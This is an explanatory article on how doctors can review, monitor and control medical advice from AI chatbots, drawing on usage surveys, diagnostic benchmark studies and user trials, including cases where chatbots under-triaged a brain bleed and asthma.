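# The physician's role in overseeing medical advice from AI chatbots

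## What does it mean for a doctor to oversee a chatbot?

AI chatbots are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language, and many people now ask them medical questions. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns how to produce such answers from very large amounts of text. The best-known chatbot is ChatGPT, from the US company OpenAI. Physician oversight is a loose term for doctors checking the medical advice chatbots give, monitoring how well they perform, or limiting what they may do. These jobs are quite different, and picturing one patient helps to tell them apart.

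In 2024 researchers at the University of Oxford and elsewhere gave volunteers vignettes, written patient cases for testing doctors or models, and had them consult a chatbot as though they were the patient. One vignette described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed into the space around the brain that can be fatal. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that two volunteers described its symptoms in very similar words and got opposite advice. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. One had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", according to the message quoted in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, and the reply correctly recommended emergency care. The other wrote of a "terrible headache". The reply, printed in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently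 wrong, study shows* (2026), suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room, fluids and painkillers, but included no question about how the headache had started.

A doctor assessing a severe headache would first want to know how fast it came on and how soon it peaked. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the National Health Service in England, tells clinicians to establish both. A headache that peaks within one to five minutes is a warning sign of a bleed. Most people with such a headache turn out not to have one, so a bleed might not top the differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The disposition, meaning the recommended next step on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, is still the emergency department, because advice based only on the most likely diagnosis, such as migraine, could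 kill a patient who has a bleed.

The model in those conversations, GPT-4o, is now old. In July 2026 an OpenAI executive said that the company's latest models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, based on its own evaluations (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*). The case is still useful because the part a doctor could play in it depends almost entirely on where the conversation takes place.

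### One headache in three settings

Suppose the person who left out the word "suddenly" is a real patient, typing into a consumer chatbot at home on a Sunday evening. The reply arrives in seconds, and nobody else reads it. Doctors worked on the system beforehand. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have graded over 700,000 example answers, and whose comments become scoring rules for the company's models. Automated monitors also scan live conversations and flag possible factual errors. OpenAI reported that the share of health answers with at least one flag fell by 71% in two months.

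A monitor of that kind might not catch the headache reply. Rest, fluids and painkillers are ordinary advice for a migraine, and the reply said only that the patient might have one. The problem was that the chatbot didn't ask a question it should have asked, which is harder to flag than a false statement.

*ChatGPT ahora analiza la actividad física y salud en Android* (Infobae, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not intend ChatGPT's health features for diagnosis or treatment, and that it tells users with urgent symptoms to get professional help at once. That warning works for people who already know their symptoms are urgent, but this patient was trying to find out whether theirs were.

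If the same patient uses a chatbot on a clinic's website, the chatbot collects the history and drafts a diagnosis and a disposition, but the patient receives neither until a doctor has read the conversation and approved the draft. This is called asynchronous oversight because the doctor comes in after the chat has ended. A doctor who reads "terrible headache", "stiff neck" and "light hurts" can see that the conversation doesn't mention how the headache began, and call the patient to ask.

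But the doctor may not read it until Monday morning. NICE says anyone with a suspected bleed should go to an emergency department immediately. The risk of a second bleed is highest in the first 24 hours, and a CT scan is most accurate within six hours of the first symptoms, so waiting in the queue is dangerous for this patient. A clinic that runs such a system therefore needs rules for escalating cases from the chatbot to a human clinician. One rule might be that any severe headache with a stiff neck goes straight to the duty doctor, whether or not anyone has approved a draft.

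In the third setting, the patient is sitting in front of a doctor, who types the question into the chatbot. The patient never sees the chatbot's answer. The doctor can ask about the onset, look at the patient, and test whether bending the neck hurts, a sign on NICE's list that is hard to check through a text box. But the chatbot still has only what the doctor types. A doctor who enters "severe headache, dislikes light" and forgets the onset has sent the volunteer's message in professional language, and the chatbot may answer that it is migraine.

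Companies sell AI tools for doctors to consult, and these tools can increasingly take actions as well as suggest them. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, from November 2026, announces better clinical answers and agents that operate healthcare software.

### Review, monitoring and control

People use "oversight" for every role a doctor might play in these cases, which causes a fair amount of confusion. Three narrower words are more useful.

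Review means that a doctor checks a particular answer and approves, edits or rejects it. Monitoring means watching a system's performance over many cases, through samples of its answers, alerts and data on what happened to patients. Control is the power to decide what a system may do and to switch it off.

Here is how each might look for the headache patient. Practice varies, so the entries for the clinic and the consulting doctor describe plausible arrangements.

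| | Consumer chatbot | Clinic's chatbot | Doctor who consults a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Nobody checks this patient's answer. | A doctor reads the conversation and approves, edits or rejects the draft. | The doctor weighs the answer against the history and the examination. |
| Monitoring | The company scans live traffic and tests its models on sample cases. | The clinic audits a sample of headache cases and finds out who later went to hospital. | The hospital tracks how often the tool's suggestions omit a dangerous cause. |
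| Control | The company sets the chatbot's behaviour. The patient can only stop using it. | The clinic decides which complaints the chatbot may handle, and can take headaches off the list. | The hospital chooses the tool and its permitted uses. The doctor can ignore it. |

By these definitions, the physicians' grading of 700,000 answers at OpenAI is closer to monitoring. The company uses the grades to build and measure its models, and it keeps control. The grading is not review because, although physicians read every answer, no patient was waiting for the verdict.

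Review, audit and control can also be separate within a single clinic. A doctor might spend all day approving drafts from a system that management bought, with no say over which patients use it. Review is also a poor way to notice patterns. If a chatbot mishandles one headache in fifty, a doctor who reads ten of its headache cases will most likely see nothing wrong. An audit of a thousand would find about twenty failures, but it can help those patients only if it happens in time, and it can prevent more failures only if somebody has the power to change the system.

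Doctors seem to want a say in whether their practice adopts AI. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 55% of respondents wanted to be consulted about the decision and another 30% wanted to be responsible for it. When asked what would help them adopt a tool, 88% said it was important that a trusted body validate its safety and efficacy and monitor it over time.

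### How many people use chatbots for health

The consumer setting is by far the largest. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people a day brought health questions to ChatGPT in January 2026. Health made up over 5% of all messages, or billions a week. The number of people asking health questions each week grew from 230 million in January to more than 300 million in July, when OpenAI published *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). If the daily number grew at the same rate, it passed 50 million by the summer.

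Reviewing just one answer for each of those 40 million people, at one minute per answer, would take more than 80,000 doctors doing only this for eight hours a day, every day of the week. The total number of example answers that OpenAI's physicians have ever graded is less than 2% of the number of users in a single day.

Patient surveys provide evidence that doesn't depend on a company's own logs. The research group West Health and the pollster Gallup surveyed 5,660 US adults between October and December 2025. One in four had used AI for health information or advice, which West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) estimates is equivalent to over 66 million people. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 84% still saw a healthcare provider, while 14% skipped a visit because of what the AI told them. (West Health projects this to 14 million people, but 14% of 66 million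 is about 9 million, so the percentage is more reliable.) *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports from the same survey that only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of the information, so trust doesn't seem to drive this use.

A newer poll, Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, comes closer to the headache case. It surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 25% ever use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. The second group is asking for a disposition, regardless of any terms of service about diagnosis.

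On the doctors' side, the American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Its headline figure is that 81% use AI or are aware of it in their practice, but this includes 9% who weren't sure which tools their practice offers. The share who use at least one is 72%, up from 48% in 2024. These tools include billing and translation software, so the total says little about medical advice. The individual uses are more informative:

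| Use in the doctor's own practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

The draft replies are the closest thing in everyday practice to the clinic's chatbot. Software writes them, and a doctor is supposed to read them before they are sent. Nearly one in five doctors already works this way at least some of the time.

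Doctors know much less about how their patients use AI at home. In the same survey, 30% of physicians thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them so, and 29% said no patient had ever mentioned it. This is a basic obstacle to overseeing consumer chatbots, because the headache patient's own doctor would be well placed to correct the advice but doesn't know the patient received it.

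### When the supervisor may know less

Supervision has a long history in medicine, and the more expert person usually checks the less expert one. In a typical example, NICE's guideline on brain bleeds calls for hospital patients who may have one to be urgently reviewed by a "senior clinical decision-maker", a clinician with the training and experience to confirm the signs and order further tests. This can be a consultant, or a more junior doctor with the necessary competence. The arrangement makes sense because the senior person has probably seen more bleeds and can be expected to spot what the junior missed.

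Medical licensing and the legal standard of care are both based on a similar assumption, that the person who signs off on a decision is able to judge it. Doctors earn a licence to practise medicine through training and examinations, and the authorities can take it away. The standard of care is what a reasonable clinician would do in the circumstances, and courts use it to decide whether a doctor was negligent.

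Chatbots now match or beat doctors on many tests of medical knowledge. In one comparison that OpenAI ran, a panel of physicians even rated a free model's answers above those that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. If such results carry over reasonably well to real patients, which is a separate question, then the doctor who approves the clinic's drafts is checking the work of a system with more medical knowledge. The usual reason for having a supervisor, that the supervisor knows more, no longer applies.

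Even a doctor who knows less than the chatbot overall might catch its mistakes, much as a proofreader can correct a physicist. The doctor may have information that the chatbot lacks, such as how the patient looks and whether their neck is stiff. The doctor may also be there so that an identifiable person answers for the decision, or so that someone can stop the system when it goes wrong. These purposes call for different arrangements. A doctor who is there to supply missing facts needs to see or phone the patient. One who is there to stop the system needs performance data and the authority to act on them, and may not need to read individual answers.

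A doctor's review can also do harm. Suppose a chatbot gives the right disposition in 95 cases out of 100, and a doctor reviews them all. The doctor corrects three of the five errors but also changes four right answers to worse ones (false overrides). That leaves 94 right answers, one fewer than without the review. With only two false overrides, there would be 96. Knowing whether the doctor or the chatbot would score higher on an examination isn't enough to tell which of these outcomes a clinic will get.

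## Do chatbots know more medicine than doctors?

Chatbots outscore doctors on most written tests, at least when the doctor is a generalist working alone. But knowing medicine involves several abilities. Recall is knowing facts such as which drugs interact or which rash goes with which infection. Diagnostic reasoning is working out the disease from a patient's findings. Range is being able to do both across fields as different as kidney disease and childhood cancer.

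Medicine is too large for one person to learn, which is why hospitals have specialists. A chatbot could know more medicine overall than any single doctor and still know less about hearts than a cardiologist does.

### Licensing exams

Researchers first tested models on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, which mostly measure recall. Dominic King, who runs the health unit at Microsoft AI, said in Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* that "AI has become very good at getting a 100% pass rate on those."

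A near-perfect score on an exam covering all of medicine is decent evidence that a model recalls more, across more subjects, than a practising doctor who revised for it fifteen years ago. It's weak evidence of diagnostic skill, because the right answer is always among the options. An exam question about the headache patient would also have included the sudden onset, the one fact the patient left out.

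### OpenAI's o1 on published cases

A harder test dates to 1959, when Ledley and Lusted proposed in *Science* that researchers judge diagnostic computers on difficult cases. These usually come from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which doctors work through a puzzling case whose diagnosis is eventually known. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1 model from 2024, on 143 of these cases. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78% of cases and put it first in 52%. Where the researchers could score its choice of next test, it chose correctly in 87.5% of cases. An earlier study had scored doctors on 101 of the same cases, and the model did better than they did.

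Three smaller experiments reused cases that other researchers had already given to doctors:

| Task | o1-preview | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the reasoning in 20 teaching cases (perfect scores) | 78 of 80 | Senior doctors 28 of 80, trainees 16 of 72 |
| Decide how to manage 5 patients (median score) | 89% | 34%, with their usual references |
| Diagnose 6 unpublished cases (median score) | 97% | 74%, with their usual references |

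These results vary by task. The first task scores how well someone writes down their reasoning, and language models are best at fluent writing. For the headache patient, a more important measure from the same teaching cases is the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses listed. The model's median was 92%, which was not significantly better than the doctors'. The gap on the six unpublished cases also fell just short of statistical significance. The gap was very large on the management cases, but there were only five of them.

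A fifth experiment compared o1-preview's estimates of probabilities, such as how likely a disease is after a positive test, with those of 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians' estimates varied far more widely than o1-preview's, but o1-preview did only modestly better than GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

### The emergency department records

The sixth experiment is the most informative because nobody had edited its cases for teaching. Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The full o1 model and two senior doctors in internal medicine read the same text at three points and listed up to five diagnoses each time. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing which ones the model had written. When asked to guess, they nearly always said they couldn't tell.

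The table counts the lists that contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one, out of 76.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67%) | 42 (55%) | 38 (50%) |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72%) | 47 (62%) | 40 (53%) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (82%) | 60 (79%) | 53 (70%) |

The model was ahead of the better doctor by nine patients at triage and by two at admission. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two points of assessment.

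One patient with a blood clot in the lungs improved, then got worse. The medical team suspected the medication wasn't working. According to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), an AI model found a history of lupus in the patient's records and correctly proposed that the lupus was inflaming the heart.

The headline of that story is slightly off, since the two doctors were internists, not emergency physicians, and never met the patients. The experiment therefore supports a comparison with a good hospital generalist who gives a second opinion from the notes. Brodeur and colleagues call it a proof of concept, because emergency departments mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and often name the disease later.

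### Microsoft's test of asking the right questions

In all these experiments, the model receives the findings in large portions and never has to ask for anything. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, removes this advantage by turning 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into question-and-answer exercises. The person or model being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then can ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the case file and releases a finding only when specifically asked for it. Another model marks the final diagnosis. The bill for each case includes $300 per visit and the price of each test at a US health system.

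Microsoft's own system was the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to needless expense and one checks the output for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel instructions, OpenAI's o3 model treated antibiotic poisoning as the likely cause, ordered tests including a brain scan, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With them, it asked the patient about hand sanitiser, confirmed the answer with a blood test and spent $795.

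For comparison, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 generalists in the US and UK to work on the 56 most recent cases. Seventeen were in primary care, and the group had a median of 12 years' experience.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 80% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

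The best doctor scored 41%. Most of the accuracy came from o3 itself, and the panel mainly lowered the cost.

The 20% figure is a poor estimate of what generalists can do, because the researchers barred them from using search engines and other online sources. They did this because the answers are on the internet. Microsoft's follow-up in *Science*, from October 2026, let the doctors use references. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, they got 36% of the published cases right, against 83% for MAI-DxO. The follow-up added 325 cases from a database of emergency admissions, of which the doctors got 47% right and the system 80%.

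### Newer models

The newest model in the October results is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that it solved 72% of the published cases with a short, plain prompt and almost 87% with the panel instructions. The older GPT-5 had solved 79% with the plain prompt, so a newer model doesn't necessarily diagnose better. On the emergency cases, the instructions made almost no difference, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85% either way, nearly 40 points above the generalists with their references.

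Published comparisons with doctors lag some months behind the models, and companies have released newer models since April. Those models would have to be much worse than GPT-5.5 to score below a generalist working alone on this kind of test, so as of late 2026 the models are well ahead.

### One case from start to finish

The appendix to Nori and colleagues' paper contains a transcript of MAI-DxO working on a case on 26 June 2025, the day the *New England Journal of Medicine* published it. The transcript illustrates both the skill and the artificiality well.

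The system starts with the information that a 63-year-old woman has breathlessness and swelling, and that soft tissue has thickened at the back of her abdomen, in the middle of her chest, and around her heart and blood vessels. Scans revealed the thickening. A clinician would have met a breathless woman with swollen legs, which usually means something much more common, such as heart failure, and somebody had to decide that she needed a CT and an MRI. According to the case file, her breathlessness had begun about two months earlier and the CT was eight days old.

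MAI-DxO then asks fifteen questions in three rounds. The gatekeeper's replies include a dry cough, great thirst, and "orthopnea requiring three pillows", which means she gets short of breath when she lies flat. Patients don't talk like that, so a clinician might instead hear "I'm not sleeping well" and have to find out why. When MAI-DxO asks about scans, the gatekeeper gives the full findings at once, including thickened tissue around both kidneys and the aorta.

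The system now ranks three candidates. The first is IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that makes tissue swell and scar, followed by Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which abnormal immune cells invade organs and bones, and then lymphoma. The system orders a cheap blood test for IgG4. The result is normal, so Erdheim-Chester disease moves to the top of the list and IgG4-related disease to the bottom. Before ordering a biopsy, MAI-DxO specifies which cells would confirm Erdheim-Chester disease. The biopsy shows those cells, and X-rays of the legs show the matching changes in the bones.

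This reasoning is sensible. The system named the evidence that would settle the question and dropped its first idea when a test came back negative. But the transcript shows that the gatekeeper made up nine of the fifteen answers to fit the case, including the IgG4 result, the biopsy and the X-rays. The other answers came from the journal.

The gatekeeper did this by design. In early trials it answered "not available" to anything missing from the file, so players could tell they were on the wrong track. A panel of physicians later reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis. The human players used the same gatekeeper, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The exercise is still much easier than practice. In a hospital, someone has to put a needle next to the kidney of a woman who can't lie flat, then wait for a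 pathologist, who may find the sample too small.

The gatekeeper also retains all its information and gives a clear answer when asked how a headache started, whereas a frightened patient may forget details or answer unclearly.

### How much do the objections take away?

Critics often point out that a doctor has already summarised these cases, and that selecting the relevant facts is a large part of diagnosis. This is a serious problem for the published cases and a lesser one for the emergency records. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the o1 study, reports that the triage text included the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis, and that the admission text included the admitting team's own assessment and plan. But o1's lead was largest at triage, when clinicians had written the least. If it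 had mainly been repeating clinicians' conclusions, its lead should have been largest at admission.

The models' training data may also have included the published cases. Brodeur and colleagues checked this by comparing o1-preview's accuracy on cases from before and after its training cutoff. It fell from 80% to 73.5%, which could easily be chance, but the test was too small to rule out a real drop. Other evidence is more reassuring, since the six landmark cases have never been public, the Boston records are private, and MAI-DxO did just as well on the 56 most recent cases as on the older ones. Memorisation could inflate some scores a little, but it can't explain the pattern. It's a bigger worry for GPT-5.5 on the published cases, which are all older than the model.

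Doctors scored 20% without references in 2025 and 36% with them in 2026, so the ban on references did matter. Some of the increase may have come from differences between the two studies' cases. Even with references, doctors remained far behind the AI, as they did in the o1 study's management cases, where they had their usual resources.

The objection that Microsoft compared its model only with generalists is harder to answer. *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, from UA.News, notes that specialists or whole teams normally handle such cases, and Microsoft included neither. A primary care doctor who suspects an unusual cancer is supposed to refer the patient to an oncologist, not name the cancer, and the test gives no credit for referrals. Nori and colleagues accept this point and ask whether a model should be compared with one doctor or with a whole hospital's doctors.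 When the doctors are closer to their usual work, as the internists in Boston were with patients bound for medical wards, the gap at triage is 12 to 17 points rather than 60, although o1 is also an older model, so this isn't a clean comparison. The Microsoft results therefore support a claim about generalists but provide very little evidence about specialists in their own field.

None of the models physically examined a patient; they read what somebody else had found. The doctors in these studies were also limited to written findings, so the tests fairly compare reasoning from text but don't fairly represent what doctors can do. Adam Rodman, a Beth Israel physician and one of the senior researchers on the o1 study, acknowledged to KIOS that the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. Microsoft and Beth Israel now plan a trial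 in which consenting patients will talk to MAI-DxO alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

These tests include hardly any healthy people. This objection is less familiar, but it may be the most important one for people who consult a chatbot at home. Nori and colleagues say that their cases include no healthy patients and no benign conditions, so they couldn't measure false alarms. The Boston patients had all been ill enough for the hospital to admit them. Most people with a headache have nothing dangerous, and a system that is very good at diagnosing Erdheim-Chester disease could still recommend scans for too many of them.

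### The strongest accurate version of the claim

Given the same written facts about a seriously ill patient, the best models name the disease more often than a generalist doctor who works alone, even if the doctor can use textbooks and the internet. The models very probably also recall more medicine, across more specialties, than any individual doctor. The evidence doesn't cover specialists working in their own field, teams, or doctors who can examine the patient.

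A doctor who approves drafts from a clinic's chatbot works alone, from text, on patients they haven't met. This is awkward for oversight, because the models' lead over doctors is best established in almost exactly those conditions. A reviewer who phones the patient is no longer working under them.

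## Why does medical knowledge not guarantee good advice?

The tests in which models beat doctors begin with a written case and end with a diagnosis. To help a patient at home act on a symptom, somebody must draw out the relevant facts, judge them, decide what kind of care the patient needs and how soon, fit that plan to the patient's circumstances and wishes, explain it in words the patient understands, and follow up. Judging the facts and choosing the care depend mostly on medical knowledge. The other four steps depend on it much less, and a failure at any of the six can spoil the advice.

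### How each step can fail

With the headache patient, GPT-4o went wrong at the first step by not asking about the onset, although its reply to the other volunteer showed that it had the relevant knowledge. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes this to the way companies train these models. A model first learns to continue a text, then to give answers that people rate as helpful, and neither stage rewards it for noticing that a fact is missing. This explanation is plausible for the older models, though some newer ones ask questions fairly often.

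Even a chatbot that has all the facts must give each one the right weight, and patients supply many misleading ones, such as a friend's certainty that a headache is only a migraine. The chatbot must also decide what care the patient needs and how soon. It can rank the diagnoses perfectly and still get this decision wrong, because the decision depends on how much harm a mistake could cause as well as on which diagnosis is most likely. A possible brain bleed, for example, can require emergency care even when a migraine is more likely.

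Good medical advice also depends on the patient's circumstances and wishes. "Go to the emergency department" is enough for a patient who has a car and a friend to drive it. Someone who lives alone an hour from the hospital needs an ambulance, and a single parent with a sleeping child first needs a neighbour to watch the child. A patient with a terminal illness may have decided against any more hospital treatment.

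The patient also has to understand the advice. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing chatbots' triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), cites a 2006 survey in which 36% of American adults had only basic health literacy or less. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. Among ChatGPT's answers, those that physicians found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The laypeople also gave all the chatbots similarly good marks, while the physicians saw clear differences. The lay sample was tiny, with an average age of about 25, but the result fits the larger trial below.

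Finally, the patient may decide to wait until morning to go to the hospital, or the hospital may send them home and the pain may return. A doctor can book a call for the next day, but an ordinary chatbot does nothing until the patient types again. Some patients do return to the chatbot. *More than Decision Support* (2026), which followed people's use of chatbots over time, describes participants who used them to schedule follow-ups and decide whether to see the doctor again. But the patients who most need a follow-up may not write back.

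### The Oxford trial

The two headache conversations came from a randomised trial that measured how much good information is lost between the model and the patient's decision. Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to play the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. These included a common cold, gallstones, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lungs and the brain bleed. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed unanimously on the right course of action for each, choosing from self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

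The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four arms. Three arms used a chatbot, each running on a different model: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which also searches the web. The control arm used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each arm produced 600 answers. Volunteers had to pick a disposition and name the conditions behind their choice. The conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

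The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios, with no volunteer in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a volunteer | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Volunteer's final answer names one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
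| Volunteer picks the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

In 100 typical cases, the models could name a relevant condition in about 95. They named one during the conversation in about 69, and the volunteers ended up naming one in no more than 34.

The drop from 95 to 69 happened largely because the models didn't get the facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the volunteer's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the volunteer added symptoms later in just seven of those. One volunteer with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The volunteer whom GPT-4o told to lie down in a dark room could see in the first sentence of the headache scenario that the pain had come on suddenly, but typed "terrible" instead. That mistake is easy to make without knowing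 that the speed of onset matters more than the severity.

The models also made mistakes of their own. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Another recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation with a British volunteer.

The drop from 69 to 34 came after the model had suggested a correct condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these suggestions were right. Of the conditions volunteers listed in their final answers, 39% were right, which is barely better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. Volunteers had little basis for choosing, and one explained the choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

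The scoring probably exaggerates the total fall, because a long list is more likely to include a match than a short one, and volunteers named only 1.3 conditions on average. This affects the comparison with the control group less, because its members answered the same question in the same way. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that nearly half of their answers included one. They were also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions. The chatbots made no significant difference to volunteers' choice of disposition. Overall, 43% of volunteers chose correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

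People did no better with a chatbot than with a search engine, and were somewhat worse at working out what was wrong. They didn't seem to notice, since the GPT-4o group was more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

The disposition rows of the table show that Llama 3, the best of the three models at naming conditions, was the worst at choosing what to do. It was given the entire scenario directly, without a volunteer, so this part of the failure was not due to communication.

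Ordinary tests would not have predicted the result. Bean and colleagues collected 236 licensing-exam questions about the same ten conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the volunteers using that model got the matching scenario right. The researchers then replaced the volunteers with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios. Simulated patients presumably describe the scenario more completely than people do.

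The volunteers weren't ill, and each earned £2.25 for taking part. Real patients have stronger reasons to try hard, and can answer a question about their pain by paying attention to it instead of rereading a written description. But they may also be frightened, feverish or confused, so it isn't obvious whether they would do better or worse than the volunteers.

### Would newer models do better?

All three models were already old when the trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, and are very old now. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether real users would benefit.

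The 2024 models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given a full description, so a more knowledgeable model has almost no room to improve on that task. They got the disposition right 56% of the time, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. A newer model could also ask better questions, which is what the headache patient needed.

Disposition does seem to have improved, though not steadily. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, a 2025 preprint, compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 vignettes. The best chose correctly 78% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. In November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested more recent models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave an acceptable recommendation in 89% of its answers. It recommended care that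 was not urgent enough in four of 50 answers to high-risk cases, compared with eight for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The choice of chatbot clearly matters, but neither study included human users, so they only update the "model alone" rows of the Oxford table.

The closest thing to a repeat of the trial took place in China, where researchers tested a chatbot called LungDiag on 2,400 adults without medical training between April and June 2025. Half the participants used LungDiag, and half used ordinary web search with its AI features switched off. *دراسة حديثة*, a report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, gives the main results, which the researchers published in *Nature Health*.

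| | LungDiag | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis questions correct | 81.2% | 54.5% |
| Triage questions correct | 53.4% | 47.1% |
| High-priority cases recognised | 85.6% | 80.9% |
| Median time | 527 seconds | 461 seconds |

LungDiag runs on GPT-4o, the same model that failed to help people in the Oxford study. Its developers had added specialist knowledge about respiratory disease, and all the scenarios were respiratory, so its users had a narrower problem and a better tool. LungDiag's results are good evidence against the idea that laypeople can't use chatbots. As before, though, the chatbot helped people much more with identifying the condition than with deciding what to do about it.

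A still larger trial compared DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, with a search engine. Its registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists 6,360 participants and a finish date of July 2025. Even the DeepSeek model it tested is now well over a year old. The evidence on how well the strongest models of late 2026 judge what level of care a person needs comes mainly from tests without patients.

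### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York began testing it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 scenarios, each written once with symptoms only and once with added findings such as blood results. The team also varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care. ChatGPT Health gave 960 answers, each of which had to be one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now.

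In clear emergencies, 33 of 64 answers (52%) chose C, a less urgent option than D. In cases suitable for home care, 65% of answers recommended more care, usually an appointment, though none sent the patient to an emergency department.

In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health recognized a warning sign but still gave poor advice. The patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief, and blood tests showed slightly raised carbon dioxide. ChatGPT Health correctly described the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient was not ventilating well. It then discounted the sign, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

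Irrelevant details also changed the advice. In borderline cases, the share of answers that moved to a different level of urgency rose from 3% to 13% when the researchers added a comment from a friend or relative. When a message described only the symptoms of a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts, all 16 answers came with a banner linking to a crisis line. When the researchers added normal blood results, which are irrelevant to suicide risk, the banner never appeared.

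### How much does the 52% mean?

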